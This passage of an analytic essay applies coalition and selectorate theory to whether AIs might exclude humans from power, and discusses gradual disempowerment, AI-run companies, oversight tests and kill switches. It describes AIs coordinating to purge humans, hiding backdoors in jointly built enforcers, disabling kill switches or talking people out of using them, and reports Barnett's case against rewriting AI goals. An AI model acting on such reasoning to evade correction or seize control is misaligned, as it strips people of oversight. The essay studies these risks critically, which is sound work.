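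Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting people deal with extremely persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or with the help of a guardian AI, which voters would then have to trust. Limiting how much and how fast an AI writes might be simpler. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AIs wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for human debaters, and included many more factual claims, which seemed to persuade people whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A law could impose the same limit during campaigns, but each copy would still be as persuasive as an elite debater, and a campaign could run millions of copies at once.

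## Would AIs form a ruling coalition that leaves humans out?

Elections protect people only while the most powerful groups accept the results. If AIs stopped accepting them, people's safety would depend on whether some group of AIs needed them as allies. Political scientists and economists have several theories about which members a ruling group keeps. In the one most favourable to people, a weak group can be safe because its allies would become vulnerable without it. But this works only if the weak group has enough power to tip the balance and the stronger groups cannot trust one another's promises.

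### Coalitions no bigger than necessary

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a winning group should be as small as possible. Suppose a majority of 100 legislators can divide $51 million among themselves. Each member gets $1 million in a majority of 51 but only $850,000 in a majority of 60, so 51 of the 60 have a good reason to drop the other nine.

Riker's result requires that one side's gain is the other's loss, that members can compensate each other for support, and that everyone is rational and has perfect information. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, also quotes a looser version for real politics, in which people build coalitions just as large "as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". A group that is unsure of its strength may therefore take on extra members in case it is weaker than it thinks. AIs that could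 judge one another's strength accurately would have less reason to do this.

On Riker's theory, idle people would make poor allies because they would claim a share of the winnings and add little strength. But the theory assumes a fight over a fixed prize, and politics is often not like that. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who reviewed Riker's manuscript for the publisher, thought it relied too heavily on this assumption. According to Damiani, Shubik thought it mattered more that political dealings may go on indefinitely. That helps people only if AIs gain from continuing to deal with them. Once AIs no longer gain, dividing up human land and energy looks much more like a fight over a fixed prize.

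### Rulers who reward only the supporters they need

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed selectorate theory to explain why some rulers govern well and others steal. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. As *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) explains, leaders with a small winning coalition keep support mostly by handing out private goods, which only their supporters receive. Leaders who need many supporters rely more on policies that benefit everyone.

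A ruler with $10 billion to spend could give 100 supporters $100 million each. If the ruler needed 10 million supporters, each would get only $1,000, and they would probably prefer honest courts and good roads, which people outside the coalition can use too.

Leopold II of Belgium shows how much this can matter. At home he needed the support of a parliament and a growing electorate, and Belgium became freer during his reign. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than an armed force, and his regime used murder and mutilation to make people collect rubber. If the theory is right, AIs that treated people well while they needed human support might treat them very differently afterwards. Public goods chosen by AIs might not help people much either, because AIs would want reliable electricity but have little use for clean water or hospitals.

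The theory also accounts for supporters' fear of losing their place, but this fear works against Assadi's argument. If a leader needs ten supporters and can choose them from twenty candidates, a supporter who helps a rival take over has about an even chance of a place in the next coalition. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is about 1 percent, so supporters stay loyal and the leader can pay them less. Copying would give an AI leader plenty of replacements. An AI afraid of losing its place might then help to dispossess people, even if it worried about what would happen later.

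People outside the coalition can still threaten to revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, found that a government's response to this threat depends partly on where its money comes from. Governments that get money without much work from their citizens, for example from oil or foreign aid, tend to restrict freedoms that rebels could use to organise, while other governments are more likely to offer better public services and more democracy. An AI economy would be an extreme case of income that needs no human work.

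Selectorate theory is a better guide to incentives than to exact outcomes. The political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that its main concepts are hard to apply to dictatorships where no formal rules govern who takes power next. The members of the selectorate there are hard to identify, let alone count. A government of AIs might be even harder to describe in these terms.

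### Coalitions that can survive a purge

Once Riker's 51 legislators have shut out the others, 26 of them could shut out the remaining 25, and so on. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem in politics without binding promises. In the model, any group with enough power can eliminate the rest, and the survivors can then do the same to each other.

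In the version with majority rule, a coalition wins if it has more than half the total power of everyone still in the contest. A winning coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and powerful enough to win a fight inside the coalition. Members divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each wants the coalition's total power to be as low as possible. The ruling coalition is therefore the self-enforcing winning coalition with the least total power.

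Suppose three AI blocs have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and humans, acting together, have 1.5. The total is 13.5, so a coalition needs more than 6.75 to win.

| Coalition | Total power | Is it self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two AI blocs | 7 to 9 | No, the stronger would purge the weaker |
| Humans and blocs 3 and 4 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Humans and blocs 3 and 5 | 9.5 | No, bloc 5 has more than half the power |
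| Humans and blocs 4 and 5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Blocs 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Yes |
| Everyone | 13.5 | No, a smaller self-enforcing coalition could take over |

Humans rule with blocs 3 and 4, and the strongest bloc is left out. Blocs 3 and 4 could easily expel the humans afterwards, but bloc 4 would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel bloc 3. Bloc 3 foresees this and refuses to help expel the humans, which protects them even though bloc 3 does not care about them at all.

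Now suppose humans have only 0.5 units. They cannot form a self-enforcing coalition with any two of the AI blocs. In a coalition with blocs 3 and 4, bloc 4 could purge both partners, since its 4 units are more than half of the total of 7.5. In either of the other two coalitions, bloc 5 would dominate in the same way. The three AI blocs therefore rule together and exclude the humans. None of them dares to purge another, because the remaining two would be unstable.

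In this example, the humans need at least 1 unit of power, the difference between blocs 3 and 4. With less, they cannot help bloc 3 hold off bloc 4, so bloc 3 gains nothing by protecting them. That is about 8 percent of all power, but the figure depends entirely on how evenly matched the blocs are and could be much higher or lower.

Having more power does not always make a group safer, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out. If humans had between 5 and 12 units, they would be the strongest group, but the three AI blocs would unite against them because the blocs would then form the lasting coalition with the least total power. Above 12 units, humans could rule alone. Humans might therefore be in danger while they are still the strongest group, then safer for a while as AIs overtake them, and then in danger again.

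The model's main weakness as a guide to AI is that it keeps everyone's power fixed. Suppose humans start with 1.5 units and every AI bloc doubles in power while humans stay the same. Blocs 3 and 4 now have 6 and 8 units, so bloc 3 and the humans together can no longer match bloc 4. If the three had formed a coalition, bloc 4 could now purge the other two. A bloc that expected AI power to grow this much would do better to join the other AIs at the start, because doubling would not change the balance among them.

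People also have to act together to count as one group. If half of them stayed neutral, the other half would bring only 0.75 units, too little to protect anyone.

### Who protects whose property?

Egorov and Sonin later applied similar reasoning to property. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) describes five players who vote repeatedly on how to divide ten units of wealth. One of them, the leader, has no wealth but makes all the proposals and can veto any change. The other four have 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. A proposal needs three votes, including the leader's.

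If there were only one vote, the leader could take everything from the two richest players with the support of the two poorest. But if there were another vote, the two richest would have nothing left to lose and could help the leader take everything from the other two. The poorest players foresee this and refuse the first proposal. This is a precise version of Assadi's claim that owners protect one another because they fear being next.

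But some players in the model lose everything. In one outcome, the player with 4 units loses them all, the other three end up with 3 each, and the leader gets 1. This division lasts because the three players with equal wealth can now defend each other and have no reason to defend the fourth. More generally, players without a veto end up with nothing unless they belong to a large enough group of equals.

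Extra legal safeguards can leave some protected players worse off. If one of the three protected players gains a veto, that player no longer needs the other two. Diermeier and colleagues show that those two could each fall from 3 units to 1, or lose everything. Requiring four votes instead of three could also leave one of the protected players with nothing, because two of them could then block a proposal without the third.

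Giving a veto to a strong AI bloc, such as an AI chamber of the legislature, might remove that bloc's reason to protect anyone else. A veto held by people would protect them directly for as long as AIs respected it. The model is more encouraging for people if AIs become richer than they are, because its players defend others who are as rich as themselves or poorer, but not those who are richer. The model has no production, however, so it cannot show whether owners would work less after a seizure.

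### Why would AIs side with other AIs?

None of these theories gives AIs a reason to prefer other AIs as allies. In the example with 1.5 units, two AI blocs join humans against a third. Guive Assadi expects something similar, and argues that most natural ways to divide the world do not lead to war. Since AIs will work with people in companies and other organisations, rival groups may each include both humans and AIs. Assadi also thinks today's AIs are not culturally alien, and says the values of most leading models are closer to his own than the average person's are.

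Spain's conquest of Mexico is an example of a mixed coalition. Cortés had few Spanish soldiers, and Tlaxcala, a rival city of the Aztecs, supplied thousands of its own. As Assadi told Filan, Tlaxcala kept some of its land after the conquest. The Aztec royal family also became Spanish nobility, which made the country easier to govern. But the Tlaxcalans were useful because they could fight, and people would need some comparable strength to offer AIs.

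AIs looking for allies would also have practical reasons to choose other AIs over people. The line between the two groups is easy to see and hard to cross, so an AI that helps to exclude people need not worry that somebody will later reclassify it as human. The earlier cases of dispossession suggest that a clear line can reassure everyone in the group doing the excluding. AIs may also share more interests with each other than with people in votes on land or energy, since they need electricity and chips but no farmland. And they may be better at checking what other AIs intend than what people intend.

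Mixed coalitions would therefore depend on people having something to offer. Assadi allows that the rival coalitions may consist entirely of AIs once people are more fully obsolete. That would answer the worry about a war between AIs and humans but leave people without allies. The winning coalition could take people's property even if it had never thought of them as enemies.

### Slave revolts and the danger of a common grievance

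Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would make the line between AIs and humans a natural focal point. If every AI is someone's property, AIs that disagree about everything else share a grievance against people. He cites slave revolts that led to massacres of free people. He says slaves crucified captured Roman citizens in the Third Servile War, which Spartacus led against Rome from 73 to 71 BC. In Haiti in 1804, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

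The Roman example is weaker than Assadi suggests. The ancient historian Appian describes Spartacus crucifying one Roman prisoner, to show his own soldiers what would happen if they lost. Romans then crucified about 6,000 captured slaves. Slave revolts also did not always lead to massacres. In Jamaica's great revolt of 1831 and 1832, rebels killed about 14 white people, while the authorities killed more than 500 slaves.

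Haiti is better evidence for Assadi. France had abolished slavery there in 1794, and the Black general Toussaint Louverture then invited white planters back to help run the economy. The massacre came after Napoleon sent an army to regain control and many Haitians learned that France was restoring slavery elsewhere. This suggests a mixed coalition was possible while former slaves thought their freedom was secure. Dessalines also spared Polish soldiers who had changed sides, so even then he did not treat all white people as enemies.

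But slaves already wanted freedom, family life and safety, whereas AIs might not resent being property unless it interfered with their goals. Giving AIs rights might also fail to remove the legal line between them and humans. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to copy or improve themselves freely, and many proposals would deny them the vote. Such rules might be necessary, but they would keep "AI" as a legal category and give all AIs a shared reason to want the rules changed. Assadi's argument supports rules that depend on what an AI can do or has done, where lawmakers can write such rules.

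### Could AIs trust one another?

In the example where humans hold 1.5 units, their safety depends on bloc 3 not trusting bloc 4. If the two blocs could make a binding promise never to purge each other, they could combine their 7 units and win without the humans. Bloc 3's share of the benefits would rise from 35 to 43 percent, and bloc 4's from 47 to 57 percent. Humans would then need at least 2 units to stop the pair from winning, twice as many as before.

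The promise would not have to be perfectly reliable. Even if bloc 3 would lose everything when bloc 4 broke its word, it should take the deal if it is more than about 82 percent sure that bloc 4 will keep it. The remaining 18 percent is the humans' share of the benefits in the coalition they would otherwise join. When that share is smaller, AIs gain less by dropping humans and need to trust each other more.

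Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to cooperate perfectly, because even fully rational parties face two obstacles. One is private information. A bloc may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and proving its real strength might mean revealing something that rivals could use against it. The other is commitment. A bloc that makes a sincere promise today may break it when it becomes stronger.

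AIs might overcome both obstacles by letting each other inspect their code. But a neural network's code is mostly a huge set of numbers, and Assadi points out that such networks are opaque even to themselves. He adds that inspection might not give AIs much advantage over people, since human brains can be scanned too. That comparison is hard to accept because, as Filan notes, we already know more about the inside of an AI from interpretability research than we know about a human brain from neuroscience.

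AIs could also test a possible ally by running copies of it. Assadi told Filan that he would be very interested in a similar test before starting a business with someone, simulating that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. The test would be less useful if the ally could tell it was in a simulation, or if it later changed. To be tested, a bloc would also have to hand over a copy of itself, which a rival could study for weaknesses.

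Assadi finds jointly built enforcers the most intriguing possibility. Blocs 3 and 4 could design an AI together, give it control of some weapons or computers, and have it punish whichever bloc broke the agreement. As Bostrom and Shulman warned about such treaties, one side might hide a back door in the enforcer, and weaker AIs might be no better than people at finding it.

Copies of the same model may find it easiest to cooperate. If two blocs were copies of one model and both wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, neither would care which of them found the primes, so they would act as a single bloc with at least 7 units and could rule alone. Copies that each wanted money or survival for themselves would still be rivals, though they could predict each other well. A world with many copies of a few models could therefore have far fewer independent blocs than it seemed to.

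Filan thinks there may also be ways of cooperating that people cannot imagine, much as ants cannot imagine a contract. Assadi replied that large differences in organisation need not lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet the seller's property is safe. But that is largely because courts and police are more powerful than Amazon, and a ruling coalition of AIs would have no such authority above it.

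Assadi's stronger reply is that some AIs may be unable to use the new methods. These AIs might fear exclusion as much as people do, and the more capable AIs might still need their work. This would help people as long as the weaker AIs had enough power to matter. If every important AI could make reliable agreements with the others, the fear that protects people in these models would disappear, even if the AIs had very different goals.

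Better ways to make promises could also help people if AIs used them to commit to protecting human property. People, or AIs they trusted, would have to be able to check that an enforcer had no back door. Humans would also need something to offer in return, so the best time to make such an agreement would be while at least one AI bloc still needed their support.

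## Can humans own and govern everything on paper and control nothing?

People could lose control of an AI economy even if no coalition of AIs tried to exclude them. They might still own the companies and elect the governments, but approve whatever AIs proposed because they could not judge the alternatives. This is clearly possible, since shareholders and emperors have ended up in similar positions. How much control people would lose to AIs depends mainly on whether they could still recognise a bad decision and reverse it without unbearable losses.

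### Why owners approve what they cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, an owner and a manager must choose among several projects. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would do serious harm, so an uninformed owner will not pick one at random.

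The owner learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. If the owner knows, they pick their own favourite and gain *B*. If only the manager knows, the manager proposes their own favourite and the owner approves it. This is worth α*B* to the owner on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither knows, they do nothing. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, the owner's expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

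Suppose *B* is $100 million, the manager knows what the projects are worth 90 percent of the time, and α is 0.6.

| Share of decisions the owner makes (*E*) | Share the manager makes | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | $90.8 million |
| 50% | 45% | $77.0 million |
| 10% | 81% | $58.6 million |
| 1% | 89% | $54.5 million |

Between the first row and the last, the owner loses nearly all control but only 40 percent of the gain. An AI manager could easily make up for that loss by finding better projects. If they were worth ten times as much, an owner who understood none of them could expect $540 million. That owner would have good reason to hire the AI, and would grow much richer without making any of the decisions.

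The owner would also have less reason to check. Finding out what the projects are worth adds (1 − *e*α)*B* to the owner's gain, or $46 million in the example. If the manager always knows what they are worth and α is 0.95, finding out adds only $5 million. Checking less makes sense if the owner is right about α. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but the owner of an AI-run company would have to estimate it from decisions they could not assess.

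In the model, a manager whose interests differ a lot from the owner's does better by withholding information that would make investigating easier, because the owner might use it to overrule the manager. A manager with formal authority can't be overruled, and so gains when the owner knows more and can make suggestions. This supports Barnett's view that AIs with legal freedom would have less to hide, but the owner gets the information only by giving up the right to decide.

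An ignorant owner can sometimes keep some control. Aghion and Tirole point out that if the manager can easily prove what a project would do, the owner can refuse to approve anything until the manager has ruled out the projects that would lose money. People might use this method with a superintelligence when they can check the result, such as a bank balance or a mathematical proof. It would be much less useful for a thirty-year investment plan.

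### Shareholders and emperors

In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that the owners of America's largest companies no longer controlled them. Their favourite example was the telephone company AT&T, whose largest shareholder held less than 1 percent of the stock. A shareholder with so small a stake had little reason to study the company and little hope of outvoting its managers. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means thought shareholders' only real power was to sell their shares, which restrained managers very imperfectly. Cheffins notes in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that people began to call the large American public company the "Berle–Means corporation".

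These shareholders mostly went on receiving dividends, and their shares still carried votes. An investor who bought enough shares could dismiss the managers, as corporate raiders often threatened to do in the 1980s. But a raider has to understand a company well enough to see that its managers are running it badly, which would be much harder if the managers were superintelligent.

From 1603 to 1868 the Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military rulers, under a mandate that in theory came from the emperor in Kyoto. As Penney (2022) explains in *Promulgation of the Buke Shohatto and Kinchū Narabini Kuge Shohatto*, the emperors were largely powerless, and in 1615 the shogunate issued a code in which it told the emperor to devote himself to scholarship and the arts. Even the shogun did not always rule. Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, passed the title to his son in 1605 but went on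 ruling from behind the scenes until he died in 1616.

The University of Texas' *Founding of the Tokugawa Regime* lists the land of Japan's imperial house as rated at 141,000 koku of rice a year, and that of the Tokugawa at 4.2 million. A koku could feed roughly one person for a year, so the court was far from destitute. But in 1627 the Tokugawa shogunate declared Emperor Go-Mizunoo's decree invalid when he let monks from two temples wear purple robes, an honour for the most virtuous priests, without consulting it. He gave up the throne two years later.

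Go-Mizunoo understood the decision but could not enforce it. AT&T's shareholders could have enforced a decision if enough of them had known what to ask for and voted together. People could lose control to AIs in either way, and a remedy for one might not fix the other.

A title without power can still be useful to someone. Ieyasu worried that his enemies might rally around the emperor, and in 1868 rebels overthrew the shogunate he had founded in the emperor's name. But the new emperor was fifteen, and most of the power went to the rebels. To defeat a rival group, a group of AIs might similarly claim to be restoring human rule, and then rule in people's name.

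### When institutions no longer need people

The shoguns still needed millions of people to grow rice, collect taxes and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen to people if nobody needed them for such work. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. We easily overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

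In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money to spend, mostly from their jobs. If AIs did the work, by default much less income would go to people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. They educate people partly because they need skilled workers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to shoot. A government with AI workers, AI police and AI soldiers would have neither of these reasons to look after its citizens.

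Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers. AIs might also favour ideas they can easily pass on, whether or not those ideas are good for people.

Humans could lose control even if no AI plots against them. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that does not. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries, and many people may prefer an AI companion that never runs out of patience.

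Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to repair another could make things worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People then rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect their position. If the government also censors AIs to protect human culture, it gains power over what voters believe.

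The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are prosperous but have little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get food or keep basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

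The commenter who answered Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument. Patel had written that lawmakers in 1780 could not have imagined a company like Apple, yet the US government governs Apple without much trouble. The commenter replied that labour's share of income has hardly changed in more than a century, so governments have needed workers throughout. On this view, Apple is a poor guide to governing companies that employ no people. The commenter added that groups that lose their economic power but keep their political power seem to be rare or nonexistent, citing Europe's aristocracy as one that lost both. Britain's landowners kept their veto over most laws for about thirty years after their economic decline began, but thirty years would not reassure anyone planning for a permanent loss of work.

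This argument is strongest as an account of incentives, but it is less clear how quickly institutions change when their incentives change. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and oil money has not made its government noticeably less answerable to voters, though the government still needs Norwegian workers. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic, because rich countries support many people whose work they do not need, including the disabled and the old. However, most of those people can vote and have relatives who work.

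People might also react before they lost much influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Angry voters could interrupt it, and Patel himself worries that they will ban AI for taking their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that banned AI might fall behind its rivals, and that companies would use their money to prevent a ban. Both answers are plausible, but they don't make disempowerment inevitable, especially if several large countries acted together while their governments still depended on workers.

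### Laws that people cannot follow

Legal coexistence is supposed to protect people by giving them rights they can enforce. These rights would not help much if people could not understand the law. The law professor Noam Kolt calls this danger "legal disempowerment" in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026).

AIs already help write law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT wrote. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to write regulations. Some American federal judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions.

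Superintelligent lawmakers could change rules faster than people could learn them, or explain their judgments with reasoning that people could not follow. They might require precautions that only an AI could take, such as watching for an enormous number of possible accidents at once. They could also adjust the rules for each case, so that there would be no general rule to look up. Kolt thinks this last practice would be arbitrary power rather than law.

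AIs could also enforce rules against every minor offence. People often change bad laws by breaking them openly or challenging them in court, and both would be harder if an AI punished every breach immediately.

Only a few companies make the best models, so legislatures and courts might end up using the same AI. It could draft a law, advise the government on it and judge disputes about it, and its mistakes and biases would then affect every stage. An AI might also write lenient rules for AIs, perhaps by removing limits on cryptocurrency that got in the way of its own payments. It could get the chance without tricking anyone. Anthropic, for example, invited several Claude models to help draft the document that guides Claude's behaviour, and called them colleagues.

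Kolt therefore thinks the hope that law will restrain AIs is somewhat circular. He also warns that giving AIs private law rights could backfire. Companies got legal rights because they were useful, and some then used their wealth to reshape the law for their own purposes.

But ordinary people already live under laws they cannot understand. American federal regulations fill more than 180,000 pages, and people who need to understand them hire lawyers. This works tolerably well because clients can get a second opinion and courts can punish lawyers who betray them. AI lawyers might make the law easier to use, and Kolt allows that AIs might also apply it more consistently. The danger is greatest if every available adviser has the same bias and no person can detect it.

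### Companies that people own and AIs run

The A-corp would make the split between ownership and control a standard legal form. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes that every A-corp have human owners whose names go on record. When the owners set up the company, they give an AI manager a digital key that lets its holder sign contracts, spend money and settle lawsuits for the company. The manager can issue weaker keys to other AIs, for example one that allows spending up to $100 and another that allows only reading documents.

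The keys would leave a record of who authorised what, which would help courts and owners find out what went wrong. But an A-corp would generally pursue the goals of its top AI managers, and nothing in the scheme makes the managers share the owners' goals. An A-corp could be well organised, obey the law and make its owners rich while pursuing aims they did not know about.

The owners would keep some power because they could take the company's assets as dividends and close it down. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel think owners of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AIs by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. This bargain is fair as long as an owner could close the company in practice. If the AI held the only master key, the owner would need a court or registry to make banks stop accepting it, and that would depend on people still controlling the courts and registries.

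*How to Count AIs* answers the objection about gradual disempowerment by comparing A-corps with the alternative. Without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. A-corps would at least be visible to tax collectors and regulators, so people could use their votes to redistribute the money and restrict what AIs do.

This is a good answer to the worry about inequality, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that human votes would continue to control the state. A-corps make AIs easier to regulate if people still govern, but they do little to keep people in government.

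### How to tell delegation from lost control

People often delegate decisions without losing control. A passenger lets a pilot fly the plane but still chooses where to go on holiday. So figures on how much work AIs do can be a misleading measure of human control.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said in December 2025 that the agent had written all of his contributions to its code in the previous thirty days. Kolt cites this as evidence that Claude is already writing the code of later, more advanced AIs, and thinks programmers are beginning to give up authority.

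Cherny's statement describes only one engineer's work, and he could still control the program by deciding what the code should do, even if he doesn't write it. Control could still weaken as AIs produce more. If an engineer spends an hour a day reviewing code and AI increases the amount tenfold, reviewing it all with the same care would take ten hours. The engineer would probably check less or rely on AIs to check. We would learn more from knowing how often engineers rejected Claude's work and whether they were right to.

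Aghion and Tirole offer a better test with "contingent delegation", in which an owner lets a manager act freely but can step in later at a cost. The owner steps in only if the harm is greater than the cost, so if replacing an AI manager costs $1 million, the owner will put up with up to $1 million of harm. If nobody else can run the company and stopping the AI would cost $500 million, the owner will put up with almost anything the AI does.

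Taking over from AIs can become harder without any change in the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that AIs will soon do, which would leave fewer people able to take over. They propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision. Those measures would be useful warnings, but a company could keep control while delegating 90 percent of its decisions. It could also lose control by delegating only 10 percent, if the AIs got to decide what to tell the owners.

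A stronger sign of control would be that people had recently overruled an AI on something important and it had obeyed. Go-Mizunoo's decree about the purple robes was a test of this kind, and he failed it. An owner who never overrules an AI cannot be sure that it would obey. People would also need a way to learn about an AI's bad decisions without relying on that AI.

### Loyal advisers, voting shares and off switches

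Defenders can reply that people would have their own AIs. An AI adviser loyal to the owner could study an AI manager's proposals at the manager's speed and explain in plain language which ones to reject. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would raise the owner's chance of knowing what each project was worth. It would also weaken the pressure to drop oversight, because checking would no longer slow the company down.

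Advisers would help only if people could trust them, which raises the same problem. But an adviser may be easier to trust than a manager, since it need not control any money and its owner can compare its advice with that of others. Suppose each of three advisers gives bad advice 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong at once about 3 percent of the time. If all three are copies of one model, that could happen 10 percent of the time. Kolt's worry about relying on a few models therefore applies to advisers too. He suggests having AIs check whether other AIs obey the law, as developers already do in safety tests, but does not think this would be risk-free.

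Good advice also cannot make anyone obey. It would have helped AT&T's shareholders much more than it would have helped Go-Mizunoo.

Trammell and Ho compare ways of giving people more power over companies in an economy run by AIs. With a universal basic income, people would influence companies only by voting for politicians who taxed and regulated them. A public wealth fund would own shares, so the government could also vote as a shareholder and would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad. Under "universal basic capital", citizens would own shares themselves and could vote as shareholders without going through the state.

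Individual shares would protect people better against a government that stopped listening to them. But like AT&T's shareholders, millions of small shareholders would have little reason to study any company and no easy way to act together. A public fund could hire experts and vote as a block, which Trammell and Ho count among its advantages. But the fund would also give the state more power over citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Spreading the shares among several funds with elected boards might reduce both problems, provided the boards had advisers they could trust.

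The most extreme option Trammell and Ho describe is to give each citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that would let its owner redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. They compare using the switch to a strike, in which workers withdraw their labour. They admit the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly.

The switches have an advantage over a vote because people could use them without understanding what the AIs were doing, just because their income had stopped or their government had cancelled an election. The switches would work even if every adviser lied about why this had happened. However, AIs would have good reason to disable them or to persuade people never to use them. AIs that ran on the equipment might also see the switches as a threat to their lives, which would conflict with a legal order meant to make both sides feel safe.

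The threat would also fade if AIs built new equipment without switches. If the switches covered everything at first and the economy then grew tenfold using machines without them, shutting down the original equipment would stop only about a tenth of production. People would therefore have to insist on switches in new equipment while they still had the power to do so.

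## Do these proposals accept that AIs will replace humans?

Some defenders of legal coexistence expect people to lose control of the world to AIs, and Barnett and Hanson think this could be acceptable. Salib and Goldstein hope to avoid that loss of control, and none of the defenders argues for human extinction. Critics who call these proposals a disguised handover are right that some defenders expect one, but those defenders mostly don't hide it.

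"Replacement" can mean at least four things:

- People have a smaller share of the world's wealth and population.
- People lose the final say, so that AIs can overrule them on anything important.
- Human values stop guiding the future.
- People die out.

Any of the first three can happen without the others. Humans who owned 1 percent of everything might still be able to block a law. Humans might stay in charge for a thousand years and still come to value things that would disgust us.

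People also delegate many decisions without losing the final say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, owners who could still dismiss their AI managers would not have been replaced, even if they rarely did so.

### What each defender expects

Barnett expects people's share of income to become very small. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that the word "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. People might receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well, or they might be poor and oppressed forever. He thought the first future was acceptable and more or less the default.

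Guive Assadi also expects that AIs will eventually own most things. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel says AIs will totally outcompete people economically, so people's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He wants people's shares to keep their value and the government to be able to tax AIs and pay everyone an income. Patel accepts that people will lose their economic role, but his plan requires a government that still acts for them.

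Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety, and call human survival and flourishing an extremely important goal, though not the only one. To keep a lasting balance of power between people and AIs, they suggest limiting how fast AIs grow stronger and making people more capable, perhaps by connecting brains to computers. AIs might pay for this if it let people do more useful work, much as American firms invest in factories abroad. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein hope that people and AIs will be like two superpowers, each too strong for the other to attack.

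They also consider the worry that people could not revoke AI rights once granted. They reply that if AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the AIs' legal rights would not stop them. This assumes that people would still be strong enough to act, which is plausible with early AIs but not with a superintelligence that had already won.

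### Barnett's case for a peaceful handover

Barnett followed his practical case for AI rights, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, with a moral one. In it he distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose much of their relative wealth, social power, prestige and decision-making authority but go on living alongside AIs. He would not call disempowerment peaceful if AIs overheated the atmosphere, stole all of humanity's wealth, or subverted courts and governments so completely that people lost all their rights.

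Barnett thinks a peaceful handover need not be bad, partly because individuals can do well while their group declines. Many aristocrats, for example, got richer during the Industrial Revolution, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. But his main argument is that it is wrong to discriminate against a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. We let children grow up, gain the freedoms of adults and become powerful, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same to an AI with a similar kind of mind.

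Barnett also asks us to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. If the child develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents may rewrite its mind. He expects most people to find this horrifying, and thinks many alignment researchers propose something very similar for AIs.

One weakness is that Barnett defines a peaceful handover partly by its outcome. A handover that ended in mass poverty would not count as peaceful, but people would have to decide whether to give up authority before they knew the outcome. He also describes people and AIs as sharing power, yet says human influence might become very low. People with so little influence could do little to keep the arrangement peaceful.

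The comparison with children is also imperfect, because nobody can produce a billion children in a year, as someone might with AIs. Barnett accepts that we know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, and so favours giving AIs freedoms gradually.

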